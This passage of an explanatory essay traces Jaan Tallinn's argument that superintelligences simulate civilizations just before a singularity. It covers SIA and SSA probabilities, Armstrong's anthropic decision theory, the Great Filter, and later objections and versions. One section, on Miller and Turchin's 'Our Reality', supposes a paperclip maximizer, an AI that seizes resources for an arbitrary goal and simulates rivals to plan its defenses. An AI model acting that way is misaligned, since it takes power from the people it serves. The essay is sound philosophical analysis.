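A prior against large populations is not enough to favor the tree, because some alternatives have a small total population but many people like us. Armstrong imagined superintelligences that simulate only people close to the singularity and fill in earlier history with general statistics. If the statistics take no computation, fifteen stage-runs produce 15 civilizations at our stage, compared with 8 in W1. The advantage grows if the tree branches less. In an eleven-stage tree with an average of 1.1 continuations, only about 14% of people live in the last stage, so a simulator that ran only that stage would produce about seven times as many of them with the same computation.

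Armstrong said that we must consider such simulators very unlikely beforehand, or they will dominate the model. He found this reasonable but stressed that it is an assumption. If the simulators do exist, the tree would lose support, but Tallinn's broader conclusion would still hold, because their subjects are also simulated people who live shortly before a singularity.

So far, the number of civilizations at our stage has stood in for N, but most of them might not be human. A superintelligence that simulated only human civilizations would get an enormous boost from SIA over one that also had to simulate many aliens. If one civilization in a million in Tallinn's search were human, a human-only superintelligence could produce a million times as many humans with the same resources. Simulating only humans would be a poor way to find unfamiliar minds, which was the purpose of the search, but that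 purpose doesn't affect the boost from SIA.

At the extreme, a superintelligence might be obsessed with simulating only you, repeatedly. SIA would make this the most probable hypothesis if its prior probability were not tiny. A simulation of the present generation contains about eight billion minds, so the same resources could simulate one person eight billion times, ignoring the computation needed for the surroundings.

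A prior that small can be justified in a principled way. An obsessive simulator could have chosen any of the eight billion people alive, so without a reason to expect a preference for you, the hypothesis that you are the one chosen should get only one eight-billionth of the probability that such simulators exist. SIA then multiplies it by eight billion, which cancels the first factor and leaves the prior for obsessive simulators in general. That prior may be low, but it doesn't need to be astronomically low. The same method works for species, but it works less well for someone like Fred, because simulators would have a reason to choose a person who might shape a singularity.

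### Decisions instead of probabilities

Armstrong applied SIA because most people who discuss these problems use anthropic probabilities. He did not think such probabilities are meaningful and believed that only decisions matter. Carlsmith, by contrast, defends SIA as a guide to what people should believe.

A later post, *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, shows why the probabilities are troublesome. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, she wakes in room 1 on Monday. On tails, there are two copies of her, one in room 1 and one in room 2. She sees her room number on Tuesday. Before the toss, her probability of heads is 1/2. If she sees room 1, which is occupied either way, the natural answer is still 1/2. If she sees room 2, it is 0. But her Sunday probability should be a weighted average of her possible Tuesday probabilities, and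 a weighted average of 1/2 and 0 is below 1/2 unless she gives no chance to seeing room 2. Under SIA, her probability of heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she knew she would wake. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 when she wakes and rises to 2/3 if she sees room 1.

Armstrong's alternative, anthropic decision theory, uses only the ordinary probabilities, the person's goals and the fact that identical copies will make the same choice. In the usual version of the story, Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, without remembering the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains of all her copies, a price of £x gives an expected gain of 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy below £2/3, as if she accepted SIA. If she averages over her copies, it is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, so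 she should buy below £1/2, as if she accepted SSA. A selfish Beauty could use either price, depending on which copies she counts as herself. The same two prices apply to a coupon that pays £1 if we live in W1 rather than W3, because W1 contains twice as many people in our position. The theory still works with infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how much the person can value any outcome.

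## Objections and later versions, 2012 to 2026

A reader who commented on Armstrong's post liked Tallinn's proposal but saw two problems with it. One was that we seem to live too early. If superintelligences simulate history as efficiently as possible, and the number of simulated people grows exponentially until the singularity, we should expect to be a fraction of a second away from it, but we seem to be years or decades away.

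### How far from the end

Suppose that every step of a very long tree has b continuations, and that all steps last equally long and contain equally many people. The share of people who live exactly j steps before the last stage is then

(1 − 1/b) × b^(−j),

and the share who live j or more steps before it is b^(−j). If b is 2, only about 1 in 1,000 live ten or more steps before the end.

To turn this into a prediction about dates, we need to know how long a step lasts, and Tallinn didn't say. What matters is the time D in which the simulated population doubles, which depends on both the length of a step and the amount of branching. The chance of living at least t years before the singularity is roughly 2^(−t/D). For someone who thinks the singularity is twenty years away, this gives:

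| Doubling time | Chance of being at least 20 years from the end |
|---|---:|
| 1 month | 1 in 10^72 |
| 1 year | 1 in a million |
| 5 years | 6% |
| 10 years | 25% |

The commenter assumed that an efficient search would use very short steps. But if a superintelligence split a history one second before the singularity, it would get two almost identical minds, which is little help in a search for different ones. A change has to come early enough to affect the outcome, for instance by putting someone else in charge of a project. If such changes take years to have an effect, the doubling time could be long enough to answer the objection.

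In *Em Econ, London Style*, the economist Robin Hanson announced Tallinn's London talk that December and described its subject as the "incredible coincidence" of being born "just decades" before a singularity. Although decades are almost nothing compared with the era that follows, they are a very long time in a tree that doubles every year.

A tree like that would also contain few people in our position. If its histories last a century and each splits in two every year, about one simulated person in two million lives twenty years before the final year, compared with one in a hundred in separate histories of the same length. With the same computing power, separate histories therefore produce about 21,000 times as many people at that point. If we knew we were twenty years from the end, SIA would count heavily against the fast-growing tree.

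### What the simulators want to know

The commenter also objected that superintelligences are presumably more interested in minds like their own than in people who live before a singularity. If they used only a small part of their resources to simulate early history, most minds would still live later and "why now" would remain a puzzle.

If minds from both eras take the same computing power to run and simulators devote a millionth of their computing power to early history, about one simulated mind in a million lives before a singularity. Living then would still be a coincidence, though a far smaller one than Tallinn's 1 in 10^24. That millionth could still include an enormous number of people. With Bostrom's estimates, a computer with the mass of a large planet could use a millionth of its capacity to simulate all of human history every fifteen seconds. The objection therefore leaves the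 case for being simulated mostly intact but weakens the explanation of why we live before a singularity rather than after one.

Another commenter replied that origins matter to anyone who wants to understand which superintelligences they might meet. That is a good reason to simulate some early history, but not to devote most of one's resources to it. In Tallinn's version, the simulator also wants to talk to the minds it finds, and a long conversation could take more resources than simulating the history that led up to it.

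A simulator that only wants to know which minds arise could stop at the singularity. One commenter proposed a motive of this kind in 2011, suggesting that superintelligences simulate their origins to keep expansionist aliens from consuming their civilization. This motive fits a search focused on early history better than Tallinn's does.

### Alien simulators and cheap simulations

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, also expected the simulators to be aliens. Bostrom had asked what our descendants, or civilizations like ours, would do with their computers. Turchin and his colleagues extended the question to everything in the universe that might create simulations, and reduced Bostrom's three options to two: either we live in a simulation, or simulations are absent or extremely rare everywhere. Neither human extinction nor a human ban on simulations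 would stop aliens from simulating us. They added that if our extinction is inevitable, whatever causes it probably destroys other civilizations too.

Their aliens have a practical reason to simulate us. Any civilization that sees no others will wonder why, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. It could simulate many possible civilizations to estimate how often they arise and what happens to them. Histories that include the twenty-first century would be useful because the greatest dangers may occur then.

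Turchin and colleagues used a version of Occam's razor to work out which simulations are most common. Many different worlds could produce any given observation, and they expected those needing the least computation to be the most numerous. Most people, for example, have seen nuclear explosions only on a screen. They concluded that the most common simulations should be simple ones (including those centered on one person), ones of the origin of the first artificial general intelligence, and ones that resurrect the dead.

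The number of observers depends on how much computation each conscious person requires, which could be lower in a large simulation than in a small one. Eight billion people on a simulated planet share the computation needed for its oceans and weather. A simulation of one person avoids simulating other minds but still has to produce convincing parents, colleagues and strangers.

Turchin and colleagues acknowledged that if consciousness takes a lot of computing power and has no practical use, simulators will leave it out, so being conscious is evidence of living in the physical world. But they replied that consciousness may be a side effect of computation, in which case leaving it out wouldn't reduce the computing power needed.

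Carlsmith has raised a more general problem that is especially serious for the hypothesis that the simulators are aliens. Suppose you wake up as a human and read on a sign that there are ten people in all, nine simulated squid-people with tentacles and one unsimulated human. If the sign is accurate, you can tell from your arms that you are not simulated. Carlsmith argues that the same reasoning applies to small differences. If a picture of the world includes no simulated person with exactly the books on your shelf, then on that picture you are not simulated.

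Aliens searching through possible civilizations would mostly simulate squid-people, or at least people whose books differ from ours. Tallinn could reply that in a vast universe that repeats itself, some simulators also produce exact copies of us. Carlsmith thinks that without that assumption, simulation arguments work better as claims about priors. In this version, someone who believes in a physical human world that will simulate squid-people should also take seriously a physical squid world that simulates humans, because the two have a similar structure. The squid world contains your observations, and in it you are simulated. It is hard to say how much prior probability that world deserves, and Carlsmith remains wary of this version too.

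### Simulations and the Great Filter

The empty sky also leads to an argument about our own future. No civilization seems to have spread across the part of space we can see, so at least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilization must be very unlikely. Hanson called this the Great Filter. Civilizations like ours are rare if the filter lies mostly behind us, but they may be common if it lies ahead, in which case almost none of them expand.

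Katja Grace argued in 2010 that SIA favors a filter ahead of us. Let p be the probability that a star produces a civilization at our level, and q the probability that such a civilization goes on to spread between galaxies. Suppose we infer from the empty sky that pq is about 10^-10, and that before applying SIA we consider every order of magnitude of p from 10^-10 to 1 equally likely. The number of civilizations at our level is proportional to p, so SIA weights each possible value of p in proportion to p. This raises the probability that p is above 0.1 from 10% to 90%. If p is above 0.1, at most about one in a billion civilizations at our level spreads between galaxies.

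Armstrong had shown that once N, the number of civilizations that reach our level, is known, the self-indication assumption (SIA) doesn't further change predictions about the future. Here N is unknown, and SIA does affect those predictions. Since we see no other civilizations in the sky, the more of them reach our level, the smaller the share that can go on to expand.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu and Shulman (2021) objected that this reasoning counts only unsimulated people. An intergalactic civilization could simulate far more people in our position than could ever live on young planets. Xu, who wrote the post from interviews with Shulman, supposed that the civilization simulated a trillion times as many per galaxy. Other things being equal, SIA would then favor expansion with simulations over Grace's scenario by a trillion to one.

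Under SIA, expansion should therefore be common enough for civilizations to use nearly all the resources within reach. Even more frequent expansion would add few simulations, so SIA provides little information about how many unsimulated civilizations fail. Xu concluded that we live in a simulation run by an intergalactic civilization. The tree does not strengthen this result, which is consistent with Armstrong's finding that SIA favors hypotheses with more copies of us, however simulators produce them.

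The trillion-to-one factor also outweighs most doubts about whether simulated people are possible. Under SIA, someone who gave conscious simulations only a one-in-a-million chance of being possible would still favor the simulation scenario by about a million to one. A philosopher who finds such confidence absurd could take this as another reason to reject SIA. Xu did not endorse SIA and preferred approaches closer to Armstrong's decision theory.

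Commenters pointed out that the post does not make our own future look much safer. If we assume we are not simulated, we no longer count simulated people, and Grace's argument applies again. If we are simulated, following our descendants across the galaxy would take vastly more computing power than simulating the present, so the simulators would probably stop first. Turchin and colleagues had also concluded that most simulations end once they have modeled a singularity or a catastrophe that prevents one.

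### An AI that samples its rivals

Miller and Turchin (2025) combined several of these ideas in *Our Reality*, proposing that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer, the standard name for an AI that takes over resources to pursue some arbitrary goal. As it expands through space, it may meet others of its kind, and it wants to know what they will be like. It can't simulate every possible superintelligence, but evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind. So it simulates many evolved species, records which superintelligences they create, and uses the results to plan its defenses or prepare for trade.

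They explained our closeness to the singularity by arguing that the simulator probably fakes most of human history to save computing power, so most of the conscious beings in its simulations live near the end. Armstrong's imagined simulators similarly fill in the past with statistics. This explanation handles the distance objection better than a fast-growing tree does. If each run covered only the last fifty years with a constant population, 60% of its people would live at least twenty years before the singularity.

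Some of their other evidence is much weaker. They counted the complexity of our world as evidence for the hypothesis because an accurate simulation would need it, then also counted the simplicity of physics because it would save computation. They admitted that the second point counts against the first. If a hypothesis would fit either observation, each gives it little support unless rival hypotheses make that observation less likely.

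They also listed eight ways they could be wrong. Three concern the simulator's motive: superintelligences may be able to predict one another through game theory, there may be more efficient ways to estimate what evolved species create, and superintelligences may never meet because intelligent life is so rare and the universe is expanding so fast. The simulations might contain no conscious observers, or people like us might exist mainly in simulations run for other purposes. An infinite universe might make the comparison meaningless. Finally, we may not be in a simulation, and we may not create a paperclip maximizer.

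In this version, superintelligences run simulations to prepare for war, which they have no need to do if they will never meet a rival. Tallinn thought they would use simulations to communicate precisely when they would never meet. Evidence that intelligent life is very rare would therefore count against the war motive but not against Tallinn's.

Commenters suggested other motives for running simulations. One proposed a civilization that wants to see how others approach philosophy. Another noted that a superintelligence that shares its creators' values would also want to know about its rivals, so even if the general idea is right, we can't infer from it whether humans will create a paperclip maximizer.

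### Cheaper models, copies and turning points

One of the strongest objections to the post was that the simulator might not need to simulate people at all. Engineers don't model cars and aircraft molecule by molecule, because regularities let them predict the results with a tiny fraction of the computation. A simulator may be able to predict a species and the AI it creates in the same way. The post's defenders answered that our world might be less detailed than it looks, just as a tree in a dream can seem real. But the objection is mainly about minds. A simulator can save a lot of computation on trees and still run conscious people, and it may have to if their decisions are hard to predict in any other way. If population-level statistics are accurate enough, the simulations contain no conscious people, and the post fails to explain why we find ourselves living just before the singularity.

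Nesov, another commenter, objected to counting copies when making decisions. Suppose world A contains one physical copy of you, and world B contains one physical copy and 999 simulated ones. If the two worlds have equal priors, SIA makes B a thousand times as likely as A. Nesov would keep the odds even, because all the copies in a world act together to shape that one world.

The number of copies can still matter because it changes the consequences of an action. For example, a precaution might require one unit of effort from each copy and bring the physical world a single benefit worth 500 units. If everyone's effort counts equally, the precaution is worth taking in A, where the total effort is 1 unit, but not in B, where it is 1,000. Someone who added up this effort and also treated B as a thousand times as likely would be counting the extra copies twice.

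One participant replied that aliens may simulate worlds that never existed physically. If ours is such a world, no physical copy of us makes the same choices, and only our simulation and its owners matter. Tallinn's reason for acting as though the world were physical then fails, although our choices could still influence what the owners learn.

A third suggestion changes the shape of the tree. A simulator could use importance sampling, which means running more simulations where small changes lead to very different results. The commenter who proposed this gave the example of testing a poker program. Instead of playing 100 million random hands, you could deal 100,000 starting hands, play each one 100 times, and then play the 10,000 with the most variable results 1,000 times each. You would then do the same for later decisions in the game. You would spend little further time on hands that the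 program always folds.

Branching a simulated history at uncertain turning points would concentrate people around and after those points, which need not come just before the singularity. Suppose a history splits a thousand ways at a crisis twenty years before the end and never branches again. If the population stays constant, each later year contains the same number of simulated people, so being nineteen years from the end would not be surprising.

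The commenter predicted that people in such a simulation would see important events depend on coincidences with roughly even odds. This is hard to test, since an unsimulated world also has narrow escapes and people remember them. The expected excess of such coincidences may also be small. If runs are assigned in proportion to the standard deviation of the result, a standard rule in statistics, a situation with even odds would get only about five times as many runs as an equally common one with odds of 99 to 1, though the effect could build up over a series of turning points.

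### Tallinn's short version in 2026

Tallinn appears to have joined the discussion of *Our Reality*. One participant wrote "my most fun talk made a similar claim", and another referred to "jaan's video". In the Manifold interview of May 2026, Tallinn called "Why Now?" the most fun presentation he had ever given.

When a listener asked Tallinn to explain the argument, he did so in about a minute. As in 2012, he cited the coincidence of living just before the singularity and the simulators' wish to communicate, and he presented this as one possible explanation.

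He left out the simulation tree and the claim that simulated moments multiply as the singularity approaches. He also left out the limits on computing resources that had justified the tree, and the advice to act as though the world were physical. Without the tree, the short version avoids the distance objection, because a century can be attractive to simulate even if most of its people don't live in the final seconds before the singularity. But he doesn't estimate how much more often simulators would run our century than earlier ones.

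He also did not repeat his premise that people are algorithms. Without that premise, even an accurate model of how a civilization came about might have nobody in it.
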